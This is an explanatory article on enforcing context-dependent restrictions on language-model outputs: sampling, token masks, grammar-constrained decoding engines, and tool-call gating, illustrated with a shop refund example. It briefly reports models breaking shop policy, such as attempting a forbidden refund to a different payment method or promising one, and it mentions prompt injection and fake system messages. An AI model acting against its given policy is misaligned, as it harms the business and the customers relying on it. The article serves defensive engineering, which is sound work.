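# Restricting what a language model may output according to context

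## What is restricted, and how a language model generates text

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service agents run on such models, and the companies that deploy them rarely want to allow every output the model could produce. A shop may want its support assistant to chat freely but disclose an order only to the person who placed it. A medical intake form may need a bare yes or no in one field and a paragraph in the next. Because the acceptable output depends on the customer, the question and the records in a database, a fixed list of banned words is of little use. Engineers have built several mechanisms to enforce restrictions that change with context. Most of them act on some stage of text generation, and the rest control what happens to the text afterwards.

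### One token at a time

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words and roughly 30 to 40% fragments. Different models split the same word in different places. This complicates writing restrictions, because people state their rules in characters and words while the model picks tokens.

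For each next token, the network gives every entry in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. Suppose a customer asks whether an order is refundable and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "yes" with a logit of 2, "no" with 1 and "maybe" with 0. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the distribution sharpens and "yes" rises to 87%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a stop token or the text reaches a length limit.

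Operators already interfere with this draw for reasons unrelated to safety. In top-k sampling, a common way to keep the prose sensible, the software keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens. As *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains, it sets every other token's logit to minus infinity, and softmax then gives that token a probability of exactly zero. If "maybe" is removed this way in the example, the remaining two tokens share the whole probability, 73% to 27%. A list of allowed next tokens applied in this way is called a mask. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists grammar-constrained decoding beside top-k sampling. The arithmetic is the same, but top-k sampling keeps tokens with high scores, while grammar-constrained decoding keeps tokens that agree with a set of rules.

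The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. In the notation of *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, with $W_0$ as the initial context:

$$P(w_{1:T} \mid W_0) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}, W_0)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text, not the temperature. Because the probabilities at each step are multiplied, even a small chance of picking a forbidden token at each step adds up over a long text. If that chance is one in a thousand at every step, a reply of 200 tokens will contain at least one forbidden token with probability $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%.

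### Messages, tools and training

An application usually sends the model a conversation, which is a list of messages, each with a role that records where it came from. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, distinguishes system messages (from OpenAI), developer messages (from the company building the application), user messages (from the person typing) and tool messages (from a program such as a search engine or a database) (OpenAI, 2025, October 27 version). The model's messages have the role "assistant". Many people call the developer's instructions the "system prompt", which causes some confusion because the Model Spec uses "system" for OpenAI's messages.

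The application, not the model, sets these roles. A customer who types a fake system message into the chat box has therefore still sent a user message. The model may nevertheless mistake it for a real system message, because it receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) includes this trick among its test attacks. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony response format, the message layout for its gpt-oss models, shows how special tokens mark where each message begins, what role it has and where it ends.

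A tool is a program the model can call. To call one, the model generates a message addressed to the tool, usually with the arguments in JSON, a plain-text notation for data with named fields. The surrounding software parses that message, runs the program and appends the result to the conversation as a tool message. The model only produces text, so when an assistant "issues a refund", another program moves the money, and that program can reject the request.

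Models first learn to predict tokens from large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as well-conducted conversations, so that the model is more likely to follow a question with a useful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Both methods change the logits the model computes, but neither removes any token from the vocabulary.

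### The permitted set

A context-dependent restriction is a function. It takes a context $c$ and returns a permitted set $R(c)$, the set of complete outputs allowed in that context. For a yes-or-no field, $R(c)$ has two members. For a free-text reply with no limits, it contains every possible string. "Context" has to be read broadly here, since a restriction can depend on any of five things:

- The request. A bookshop's assistant might discuss any novel a customer asks about and decline to interpret a blood test.
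- The text so far, both earlier messages and the unfinished output itself. Under the retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, the agent must list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it. The same tool call is a violation before that yes and correct after it.
- The person asking: a stranger, a customer, an employee.
- The source of the data. A bank account number that the customer typed in deserves more trust than one from an email that anybody could have sent, perhaps with instructions to the model hidden inside (an attack known as prompt injection).
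- The state of outside systems, such as whether an order exists, who placed it and how they paid.

Several parties can restrict the same output. Guo and colleagues treat each role's instructions as a set of acceptable responses. They intersect these sets in order, from the most trusted role to the least, and skip any set that would leave no acceptable response.

### A shop assistant

Suppose a shop's support assistant has two tools, `show_order(order_id)` and `refund(order_id, amount)`. It may always reply in text, but it may show an order only to the order's owner. It may issue a refund only after the customer has authenticated by logging in on the shop's website, and only for an order that this customer owns. Order 1204 belongs to Ana, and order 1182, for $60, belongs to Ben. In three separate conversations, someone types "Please refund order 1182."

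| Context | Permitted set |
|---|---|
| Nobody has logged in | Any text that discloses no order |
| Ana has logged in | Any text that discloses no order except 1204; `show_order(1204)`; `refund(1204, amount)` for any amount |
| Ben has logged in | Any text that discloses no order except 1182; `show_order(1182)`; `refund(1182, amount)` for any amount |

The output `refund(1182, 60)` is in the third set but not the first two, although the request is identical in all three cases. Nobody could tell the good case from the bad ones by looking at the output alone.

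The words "any amount" appear because the rule sets no maximum refund. The third permitted set therefore includes `refund(1182, 5000)`, and a mechanism that enforced the rule perfectly would allow it. A real shop would want a further rule limiting the amount, and someone would have to write it, because an enforcement mechanism applies only the rules it is given.

The example is close to what researchers test. Under the *τ²-Bench* policy, the agent must find the customer's account by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has supplied a user ID. It must also refuse requests about anyone else. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned a similar rule from an earlier version of the benchmark into a formal condition. Before the agent may look up an order, an earlier call must have found the customer's ID, that ID must match the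 order's owner, and the order must exist. Placing the condition on the lookup rather than the reply is sensible because the model cannot disclose a delivery address that never entered its context.

Free text is harder to contain. *LedgerAgent* (2026) includes a transcript in which a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet bought with a gift card and get the refund on a Mastercard. Under the shop's policy, a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The agent replies that it will refund the Mastercard, and the customer agrees. A gate outside the model then blocks the refund and returns the reason to the model. But because the model may always reply in text, the customer has already read a promise that the shop will not keep.

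### Hard and soft restrictions

A hard restriction makes a forbidden output impossible to generate, while a soft restriction makes it less likely. For data formats, OpenAI's harmony guide says that describing the desired format in the prompt will influence the model, but that guaranteeing the format requires a grammar that the software enforces during sampling.

Kamath and colleagues measured the difference for rules like the shop's. With the policy only in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% on conformance and GPT-5 scored 83.7%. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order, and Sonnet 4.5 attempted it despite an explicit instruction not to. When software checked each tool call against the formal rules, both models scored 100% and completed slightly more tasks (Sonnet 4.5 rose from 71.8% to 75.2%). These were the frontier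 models of late 2025, and newer ones may well follow written policies more closely. The 100% depends only on whether the formal rules match what the shop meant, however well the model behaves.

*Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) reviewed the controls then in common use (editing the training data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and filters on prompts and outputs) and concluded that none could guarantee that a model would never produce undesirable output. That judgement of those methods is still fair. The review did not cover masks, which can give a guarantee, but only about things a program can check.

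Some restrictions concern the form of the output, such as a requirement that it be valid JSON, which a short program can check. Others concern its meaning, such as "no medical dosages". The string "400 mg" is a dosage in a message about ibuprofen but a salt content on a tin of soup, and "take the same as last time, and half as much again" is a dosage with no digits or units. Nobody has a program that decides such cases exactly, so a person or a classifier has to judge them, and both make mistakes.

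Hard limits can apply to more than form. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) enforces limits on what a piece of code means. Its introductory example asks for a sum of odd integers with an even total. If the model has generated "1+2", the software rules out another plus sign, which would fix the even number 2 as one of the terms, but allows another digit, because the model could still produce "1+221". Who owns order 1182 is not a question of form either, and a program can check it with one database query. A limit can be hard if a program can decide exactly whether an output belongs to $R(c)$. Where only a classifier can judge, a developer may still block everything it flags. The block is then hard with respect to the classifier's verdicts but soft with respect to the policy that the classifier approximates.

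### Soundness and completeness

A mechanism is sound if every output it releases in context $c$ belongs to the permitted set $R(c)$, and complete if it can still produce every member of $R(c)$. Either property is trivial to achieve without the other. An assistant can be sound by answering every message with an apology, or complete by having no restrictions.

Nagy and colleagues define both terms for constrained decoding, which is generation with a mask at every step. Their definition of completeness requires only that each valid output have a probability above zero, however small. They also apply the terms to the monitor, the program that follows the unfinished text and reports whether a valid ending still exists. A monitor that is too lenient lets the model continue text that has no valid ending, but this only wastes time if the software checks the finished text before releasing it, as theirs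 does. If the monitor is too strict, it excludes valid outputs that no later check can recover. This difference matters in practice because a monitor provably cannot be both sound and complete for some restrictions. One of these is type-correctness (roughly, that a program never uses one sort of data where another belongs) in the subset of TypeScript they study, for which they built a complete monitor.

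In the shop, unsoundness means that Ana gets Ben's refund, and somebody will eventually notice the missing money. Incompleteness means that Ben logs in, asks for his own refund and is refused. Nothing in the logs looks like a violation, so developers have to test for this failure deliberately. Guo and colleagues test for it using harmless requests that look forbidden. One request is for a password that the model has been told is not confidential, and a refusal counts as an error.

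A developer can enforce the rule at several points between Ben's sentence and the payment of a refund. A mask can exclude tokens from sampling, typically those that a grammar doesn't allow. A classifier can check the request, the unfinished reply or the finished one, and steer or stop the generation. Training can shift the logits so that the model tends to follow the restrictions in its context, including an order of precedence among the roles. Anyone with access to the network can alter its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another while it runs. The designer of the surrounding system decides which tools exist, which data enter the context and which calls go through, and could leave the refund tool out of the conversation until Ben has logged in.

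## How a grammar limits the next token

### Choosing from a closed list

The simplest permitted set is a short list. For a yes-or-no field, the software can mask every token except "yes" and "no". If the options are several words long, the software can number them and have the model pick a number. The caller can send a different list with each request, so even this method can adapt to the context.

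In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns only outputs the caller has defined in advance. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Jev generates no text and returns its answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds. According to the *Introduction* to TypeSafe AI's documentation, a question can ask for a choice from a list, a score on a rubric, or a number from 0 to 1 for whether a statement is true. Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so no answer can depend on another answer in the same request.

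Almeida writes that Jev never makes type errors and cannot hallucinate. The claim about type errors is easy to believe, since Jev cannot output an answer outside the list of options. Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, calls the claim about hallucination "a semantic dodge", because a model with "red" among its options can still call the sky red. Goedecke also points out that an ordinary language model can work similarly. The software writes the beginning of the answer and lets the model generate a single token, which must be one of the caller's options.

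AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a customer-support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. This would suit the shop with Ana and Ben, where a wrong estimate might start an unrequested refund check but could not result in Ana getting a refund for Ben's order.

Listing every permitted output soon becomes impractical. A refund from one cent to $5,000 has 500,000 possible values, and a free-text field has infinitely many. Developers use rules to describe the permitted set for outputs like these.

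### The decoding loop

The monitor, the program that follows the unfinished text, applies the rules. Constrained decoding then repeats these steps:

1. Ask the monitor which tokens it allows after the text so far.
2. Run the model to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Set the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
4. Apply softmax, which renormalises, so that the probabilities of the remaining tokens add up to 1.
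5. Draw a token. If it is the stop token, return the text.
6. Otherwise append the token, advance the monitor past it and go back to step 1.

A token is allowed if some valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, state this condition formally. With $R(c)$ as the permitted set, it reads:

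$$M(x) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} : \text{there is a } y \text{ such that } xvy \in R(c) \,\}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $y$ is any continuation, including an empty one. The monitor allows the stop token only when $x$ is already a complete member of $R(c)$. A monitor that applies the condition exactly never leads the model into a dead end, because every token it allows leaves at least one valid ending. The text can still reach the length limit before it is complete, and the application then receives truncated output, such as an unfinished JSON object.

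Suppose a developer wants a JSON object and the model is about to write its first token. (JSON also permits leading spaces, which this example ignores.)

| Token | Probability before masking | Legal? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Sure` | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| `{` | 0.3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `{"` | 0.1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.1 | No | 0 |

If the grammar allows only an opening brace, with probability 0.3, and a brace with a quotation mark, with probability 0.1, masking rules out every other token. The model can no longer open with something like "Sure, here is the JSON", as it most likely would have. Softmax in effect divides the two remaining probabilities by their total of 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The opening brace is still three times as likely as the brace with a quotation mark, although masking can distort the model's probabilities over a whole output.

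The software could also draw a token first, check it, and draw again if it is illegal. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, explains why engines tend to use masks instead. In the worst case, redrawing runs through the entire vocabulary while the model waits. A mask depends only on the text so far, so the CPU can compute it while the GPU runs the model. If the mask is ready before the model finishes its step, constrained generation is about as fast as unconstrained generation. The paper puts the time available to compute the mask at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, the number of simultaneous requests and the number of CPU cores.

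### Regular expressions and finite-state machines

A regular expression is a compact pattern for text, such as `19[0-9]{2}`, which matches "19" followed by two more digits. Software can convert such a pattern into a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each character. The text may end only in certain states, called accepting states. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state. A token is allowed if its characters lead to a live state, because the text can then still be completed to match the pattern.

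*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) works through a pattern for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the machine allows every token except "A". If the model picks "1", the same four tokens remain legal. If it picks ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" can follow.

Testing every token at every step would be slow, even for the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, the small model Willard and Louf used. Instead, before generation starts, their software finds all the tokens that can follow each state of the machine and stores them in an index. Each mask then takes one lookup, and the average lookup time does not grow with the vocabulary. They released the method in a Python library called Outlines.

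One of their demonstrations also shows that a pattern can restrict the form of an answer without making it correct. When they asked GPT-2 in what year Noam Chomsky was born, it produced rambling text about 1895 and a place near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only a year from 1900 to 1999, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

A finite-state machine stores only its current state. General JSON allows lists inside lists to any depth, and a program that checks the closing brackets has to track how many are open. A finite-state machine can do this only up to a maximum depth, because it has a limited number of states. Regular expressions still work for many JSON formats because the developer has fixed the fields and their nesting in advance.

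### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar describes nested structures with rewriting rules that can refer to one another. Two rules are enough for lists of strings and of other lists:

- Value → String, or Array
- Array → `[`, then one or more Values separated by commas, then `]`

Since an Array contains Values and a Value can be an Array, the nesting can go on forever.

A pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack, can run such a grammar. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) turns each rule into its own small machine. When one rule refers to another, the automaton saves its return position on the stack and enters the other rule's machine. After matching that rule, it takes the top entry off the stack and continues from that position.

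The texts `["Ana"]` and `[["Ana"]` end in the same characters but differ in what may follow. The stack is empty after the first, so the text has to stop, while the second still has one list open and must continue with a comma or another closing bracket. In some grammars, the same characters fit several rules at once. The automaton then keeps several stacks, and a token is legal if at least one of them allows it.

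An Earley parser stores a set of partly matched rules for each position in the text, with a dot in each rule to mark how far the match has got. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parser's operations with a grammar whose only valid text is "ab". In this grammar, S consists of A followed by B, A is the letter "a", and B is the letter "b".

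- **Predict:** The parser starts with S → • A B. The dot stands before A, so the parser adds A → • a. The only letter directly after a dot is "a", which makes it the only legal first letter.
- **Scan:** Once the model has produced "a", the dot moves past it: A → a •.
- **Complete:** A is now finished, so the dot in the first rule moves too: S → A • B. Another prediction adds B → • b, and "b" is the only legal next letter.

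In a real programming language, the set holds many rules. Moskal and colleagues give the example of a parser that has read "if" and an expression. One rule in the set has its dot before "then", and another has its dot before "+" because the expression may not be over yet, so the grammar allows either one next.

The Earley method works for any context-free grammar, whereas the number of states in a pushdown automaton can grow exponentially when a grammar is ambiguous. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for switching to Earley parsing in *XGrammar-2*, the successor to XGrammar. However, an ordinary Earley parser can use a lot of memory because it keeps every partial match, including those that can no longer affect the parse. Sun and colleagues' engine, Formatron, discards these unneeded matches during generation, and it ran up to twice as fast as the engines they compared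 it with.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Grammars have symbols such as "opening brace" and "string", but a language model's tokens come from ordinary text and often combine or split these symbols. The token `{"` in the worked example contains an opening brace and the first character of a field name. Moskal and colleagues show that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models splits `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}` into 12 tokens. One of them, `","`, closes a string, separates two fields and opens the name of the next field.

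An engine that accepted only one grammar symbol per token would forbid the two-symbol token `{"` and give the lone brace a probability of 1. The output would still be valid JSON, but it would be split into tokens in a way that was rare in the model's training data.

A token can also end halfway through a symbol. Willard and Louf describe a model that has written "def f", the beginning of a Python function. An ordinary parser would take "f" for the function's whole name, but the next token might be "oo(", which extends the name to "foo" and opens the list of arguments. The monitor therefore has to allow for both a complete name and one that continues.

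Most current engines handle both problems by reading each token byte by byte. They use bytes rather than characters because a token may contain only part of a character, such as one piece of an emoji. A token is legal if the monitor can accept all its bytes in order. A naive implementation checks every token in the vocabulary separately, which means 128,000 checks for Llama 3 or 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3.

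A trie, or prefix tree, avoids most of these checks by storing tokens with the same beginning on the same branch. Moskal and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of twelve tokens (a, ab, an, and, ant, 1, 10, 103, 108, 1e, 1e1, 1e2) and a pattern that allows only digits. Their engine, llguidance, rejects "a", which rules out all five tokens on that branch. It then accepts 1, 10, 103 and 108. Rejecting the "e" in "1e" rules out the last three tokens, so the engine needs only six checks for all twelve.

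The engine also splits its work between a lexer and a parser, as compilers do. The fast lexer uses regular expressions to recognise units such as numbers and quoted strings, and the slower Earley parser handles only how these units fit together. Most tokens fall within a single unit, so only 0.1 to 1% of the checks involve the parser.

A trie helps least inside a quoted string, where nearly every token is legal and the search has to visit nearly every branch. For this case, llguidance sorts the vocabulary into groups beforehand, such as all tokens of up to ten ordinary characters. If the string has room for every token in a group, the engine allows the whole group at once. In a test with about two million masks, 98% either allowed very few tokens or could use this shortcut. The remaining roughly 2% took 24% of the computing time.

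### Masks prepared in advance

Outlines can prepare a mask for every state because a finite-state machine has a fixed number of them. A pushdown automaton has no such limit, since its stack can grow to any height. XGrammar, the engine of Dong and colleagues, gets around this by looking only at the top of the stack, which records the current position within the current rule. For most tokens this is all the information the engine needs. Suppose the model has written `["An` and is in the middle of a string:

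- The token `a` is always accepted at this position, because it merely continues the string.
- A token that contains a line break is always rejected, because JSON does not allow raw line breaks inside strings.
- The token `"]` depends on the rest of the stack. It closes the string and then a list, which is right here but would be wrong if the string belonged to an object.

For each position in the grammar, XGrammar works out before generation which tokens are always accepted or always rejected, and caches the results. During generation, it looks up the current position in the cache and checks only the remaining tokens, whose validity depends on the stack, against the full stack. With a JSON grammar and the Llama 3.1 vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, Dong and colleagues counted 1,134 such tokens.

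XGrammar reduces the number further by examining what can follow each rule. After a JSON string, for example, only a comma, a colon or a closing bracket or brace can follow, apart from spaces. The engine can therefore reject a token such as `"x` in advance, whatever the stack contains. This leaves 120 stack-dependent tokens. The cache takes up 0.46 MB instead of 160 MB because at most positions nearly all tokens are legal or nearly all are illegal, and XGrammar stores only the exceptions.

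Dong and colleagues measured the time per token as they added each improvement. A plain pushdown automaton that checked the whole vocabulary took 65.8 milliseconds, about ten times as long as the model (Llama 3.1 8B) took in their serving tests. Merging redundant states reduced this to 38.3 milliseconds, and adding the cache reduced it to 0.15. Folding small rules into larger ones and rejecting tokens based on what can follow reduced it to 0.018. In the serving tests, the model took 6.3 milliseconds per token with or without the JSON grammar.

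On function calls with a required JSON format, the grammar raised the share of syntactically correct results from 62% to 100%. Without it, the model often added explanations or put the wrong type of data in a field.

### Speed and coverage in JSONSchemaBench

Developers usually write their restrictions in JSON Schema, a language for specifying which fields a JSON object has and what each may contain, and the engine translates the schema into a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 9,558 schemas from real software, grouped into ten sets that include function definitions, settings for the Kubernetes server software and thousands of files from GitHub. It compared four open-source engines (Guidance, llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar) and the closed ones of OpenAI and Google's Gemini. Guidance did best overall. Moskal, Nori and Cooper, who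 co-wrote the paper, also developed llguidance, the core of Guidance.

On the function-call schemas, Llama 3.1 8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints, about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines, and 6.4 with Guidance. Guidance can be faster than unconstrained generation because a schema often leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required field, and Guidance then inserts that text without running the model for each token. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to prepare a typical function-call schema and 8 seconds for a medium-sized one from GitHub, while Guidance needed at most about a hundredth of a second. XGrammar did not run on the same serving software. In a separate comparison, it took 67 milliseconds per token and Guidance took 37, though some of that difference probably comes from the tokens Guidance skipped.

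To measure coverage, Geng and colleagues first recorded whether an engine accepted a schema at all. They then generated one output with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and checked it against the schema. (OpenAI's and Google's engines ran with those companies' own models, so their results are not directly comparable.)

| Engine | Valid output, function calls | Valid output, medium GitHub schemas | Valid output, hard GitHub schemas | Hard schemas accepted |
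|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 38% | 13% | n/a |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% | 60% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% | 61% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% | 69% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% | 9% |

Gemini produced valid output for 86% of the function-call schemas but supported fewer than 1% of the medium and hard ones.

The gap between the last two columns is surprising for a method that is supposed to make invalid output impossible. Time limits explain part of it. Geng and colleagues gave each engine 40 seconds to prepare the grammar and another 40 to generate, and Outlines often ran out of time on schemas that limited the length of a list. The gap can also arise when an engine accepts a schema but enforces only part of it.

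The official test suite for JSON Schema makes this visible with valid and invalid examples for 45 categories of features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid example in 38 categories, compared with 8 for Outlines, 7 for llama.cpp and 1 for Guidance. But XGrammar had trouble preparing the grammar in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance. In the previous section's terms, an engine that lets invalid examples through is unsound, and one that blocks valid examples is incomplete.

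For anyone who relies on the mask as a restriction, an engine that enforces only part of a schema is worse than one that rejects it. Developers learn of a rejection immediately, but they discover a silently dropped condition only by validating the finished outputs. OpenAI's engine accepted few hard schemas, but every output it produced for them was valid.

### Engines in 2026

The OpenAI row in the table describes an old engine, which OpenAI had replaced with llguidance by May 2025. Moskal and colleagues say the switch increased the range of schemas that OpenAI supports. Llguidance is also part of llama.cpp, the Chromium browser project, and the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang.

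Moskal (2026) reports in *llguidance 1.7.0* that computing a mask took under 50 microseconds on average across the schemas of JSONSchemaBench. Fewer than 1% of masks took longer than a millisecond, and about one in 100,000 took longer than 10 milliseconds. Moskal estimates that 16 CPU cores could handle 3,200 simultaneous requests without slowing down a model that needs 10 milliseconds per token.

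*XGrammar-2*, which describes a competing engine, reports slower times for llguidance. In its tests, an earlier version of llguidance needed about 250 microseconds per token for one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 for another. XGrammar-2 was faster on both, but it averaged 126 microseconds per mask on JSONSchemaBench, more than Moskal reports for llguidance. The teams used different machines and software versions, so these figures don't establish which engine is faster. The difference hardly matters for a single conversation, since all of these times fit within the several milliseconds a large model needs for each token. Small models and servers with many simultaneous users leave less time to compute each mask.

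Newer methods do even more of the work before generation starts. Parser stack classification, developed by Li and colleagues, removes the need to check XGrammar's stack-dependent tokens separately during generation. They prove that, for any token, a finite-state machine can read the parser's stack and decide whether the token is legal. They then merge the machines for all tokens into one, which reads the stack once per step and returns a finished mask. For programming languages, this computed masks up to 700 times faster than existing methods, and for JSON up to 30 times faster, but complex grammars can take a long time to prepare.

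*Gram2Token*, an ICML 2026 paper, groups tokens that behave alike under a grammar and stores the decisions in lookup tables on the GPU, so generation requires no parser. Both methods suit a format that many requests share, because the preparation work is then spread over all of them. But an assistant whose tools vary by customer may need a new grammar for each conversation.

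## Grammars that change with the request and the text so far

An assistant's grammar can change between requests and within a single output. Between requests, the application may offer different tools. In the shop, Ben gets `refund` once he has logged in, and a stranger never does. Within an output, the text the model has already written can change what may follow. After the name `refund`, the arguments must be an order number and an amount, while `show_order` takes only an order number.

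A JSON grammar for the whole output doesn't adapt well to either the request or the text so far. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that some models mark their tool calls with XML-style tags. A JSON grammar blocks those tags, so the model can't call any tool while the grammar is active. An agent's grammar has to allow ordinary text, then a tag, then that tag's arguments.

### Switching grammars at a tag

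In XGrammar-2, Li and colleagues added a construct called TagDispatch to the usual grammar notation. The developer supplies a list of tags, each with its own grammar. In the shop, `<function=show_order>` would come with a grammar for one order number, and `<function=refund>` with a grammar for an order number and an amount. Generation then runs as follows:

1. The model writes free text while the engine watches for any of the tags.
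2. When the model completes a tag, the engine switches to the grammar for that tag.
3. The engine masks tokens against this grammar until the arguments are complete.
4. The engine returns to free text, and the model can carry on writing or start another call. A stop string, also chosen by the developer, ends the process.

To detect many tags at once, the engine uses an Aho–Corasick automaton, a finite-state machine that searches for a set of strings in one pass. If the model writes `<function=re` and then something that fits no tag, the automaton falls back to the longest partial match still possible, and the engine treats the output as ordinary text.

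Plain grammar rules can express the same switching, but they must also describe every text that contains none of the tags. With 100 tags, the plain rules took 15.5 seconds to compile, and TagDispatch took 2 seconds.

Allowing free text also weakens this design as a restriction. If the application leaves `refund` off the list for Ana, the model can still write `<function=refund>`, because an unlisted tag counts as ordinary text. The program that reads the output must therefore ignore calls to tools that the application didn't offer.

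The grammar helps a lot with calls to listed tools. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, XGrammar-2 raised the share of correct calls from 33% to 78% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 46% to 86% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the gain came from eliminating malformed calls. Without constraints, only 52% of the 70B model's calls fitted the schema. Both models date from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer such errors unaided.

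### Reusing parts of earlier grammars

Li and colleagues simulated 100 requests, each with 100 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908, to see how often requests with changing tools could share XGrammar's prepared masks. No request could reuse a complete grammar from an earlier one, but 80% of the grammars' components had already appeared. The share was 25% with 10 tools per request and 96% with 500.

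XGrammar-2 therefore caches masks for parts of grammars. For each rule's finite-state machine, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the machine's structure and the hashes of any machines it refers to. If a new grammar contains a machine with a known hash, the engine looks up the stored masks. However, some stored decisions depend on what can follow the rule, which may differ in the new grammar. In that case, the engine keeps most of the mask and rechecks only the tokens that could be affected.

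Two other changes cut the waiting time further. The engine computes most masks only when generation first reaches the position that needs them, so a tool that the model never calls adds little work. It also compresses repetition, such as a field of up to 500 characters, which would otherwise need a separate state for every possible length. On JSONSchemaBench, these changes and the cache together reduced preparation from about 5 seconds to 5 milliseconds per schema, but computing a mask took almost three times as long on average.

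Li and colleagues report that their engine compiles grammars more than six times faster overall than earlier engines. On realistic tool-calling conversations, compilation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for the original XGrammar, a delay that a customer would notice before the first word of each reply.

### Names that a fixed grammar cannot check

A grammar that requires a four-digit order number for `refund` accepts both 1182 and 9999, even if only one of those orders exists. Similarly, programming languages require a program to declare a variable before using it, and no context-free grammar can express this rule for names of unlimited length.

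A pushdown automaton can store a declared name on its stack letter by letter, but it gets the letters back in reverse order. After reading "ab", it has "b" on top, while a correct use of the name starts with "a". It could therefore check that the second name is the first one spelled backwards, but not that the two names are the same.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, give a formal proof in the tradition of Robert Floyd's argument about the programming language ALGOL 60. Suppose a context-free grammar did describe all texts in which every name has an earlier declaration. Keep only the texts of the form "declare $w$; use $w'$", where both names consist of the letters a and b. A regular expression can do this filtering, and filtering a context-free language with a regular expression always leaves a context-free language.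 Since $w$ is the only declared name, $w'$ must equal $w$. Now delete the fixed words, which also preserves context-freeness. The result is

$$\{\, w\#w : w \in \{a,b\}^{+} \,\}$$

This is the copy language, a textbook example of a language that is not context-free, so the supposed grammar cannot exist.

The proof applies only to grammars written in advance. Software that builds the mask after seeing the name avoids this difficulty. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) demonstrates this with a much longer copy. The model labels people, places or grammatical errors by repeating the whole input with tags around the relevant parts. At each step, the mask allows only tokens that continue the input or belong to a valid tag. The output failed to reproduce the input in 0.022% of 255,312 generations. In all of these failures, a reasoning model had run out of tokens or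 never finished its reasoning, which the mask did not constrain.

### Decode-time grammars

Zhang and colleagues build parts of the grammar during generation. They keep a record, called an environment, of the names that currently exist and the type and other attributes of each. Depending on the task, it might hold a program's variables, a database's columns or a command-line tool's options.

They aim to prevent what they call ghost references, which are names of things that don't exist. In one example, the small model Qwen3-0.6B was writing in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors. It wrote `T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)`, a syntactically correct matrix multiplication. The program had declared the buffers (areas of memory) `B_shared` and `C_local`, but not `ictensor_q_newQ`.

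A decode-time grammar puts slots where the names go, and each slot has a query attached, such as "all buffers in shared memory". The software then repeats four steps:

1. When generation reaches a region with slots, run the queries on the current environment.
2. Write the results into the rule as a list of alternatives, such as `("A_shared" | "B_shared")`.
3. Compile the result, which is now an ordinary context-free grammar, and mask tokens against it.
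4. When the region is complete, extract any new declarations and add them to the environment before the next region begins.

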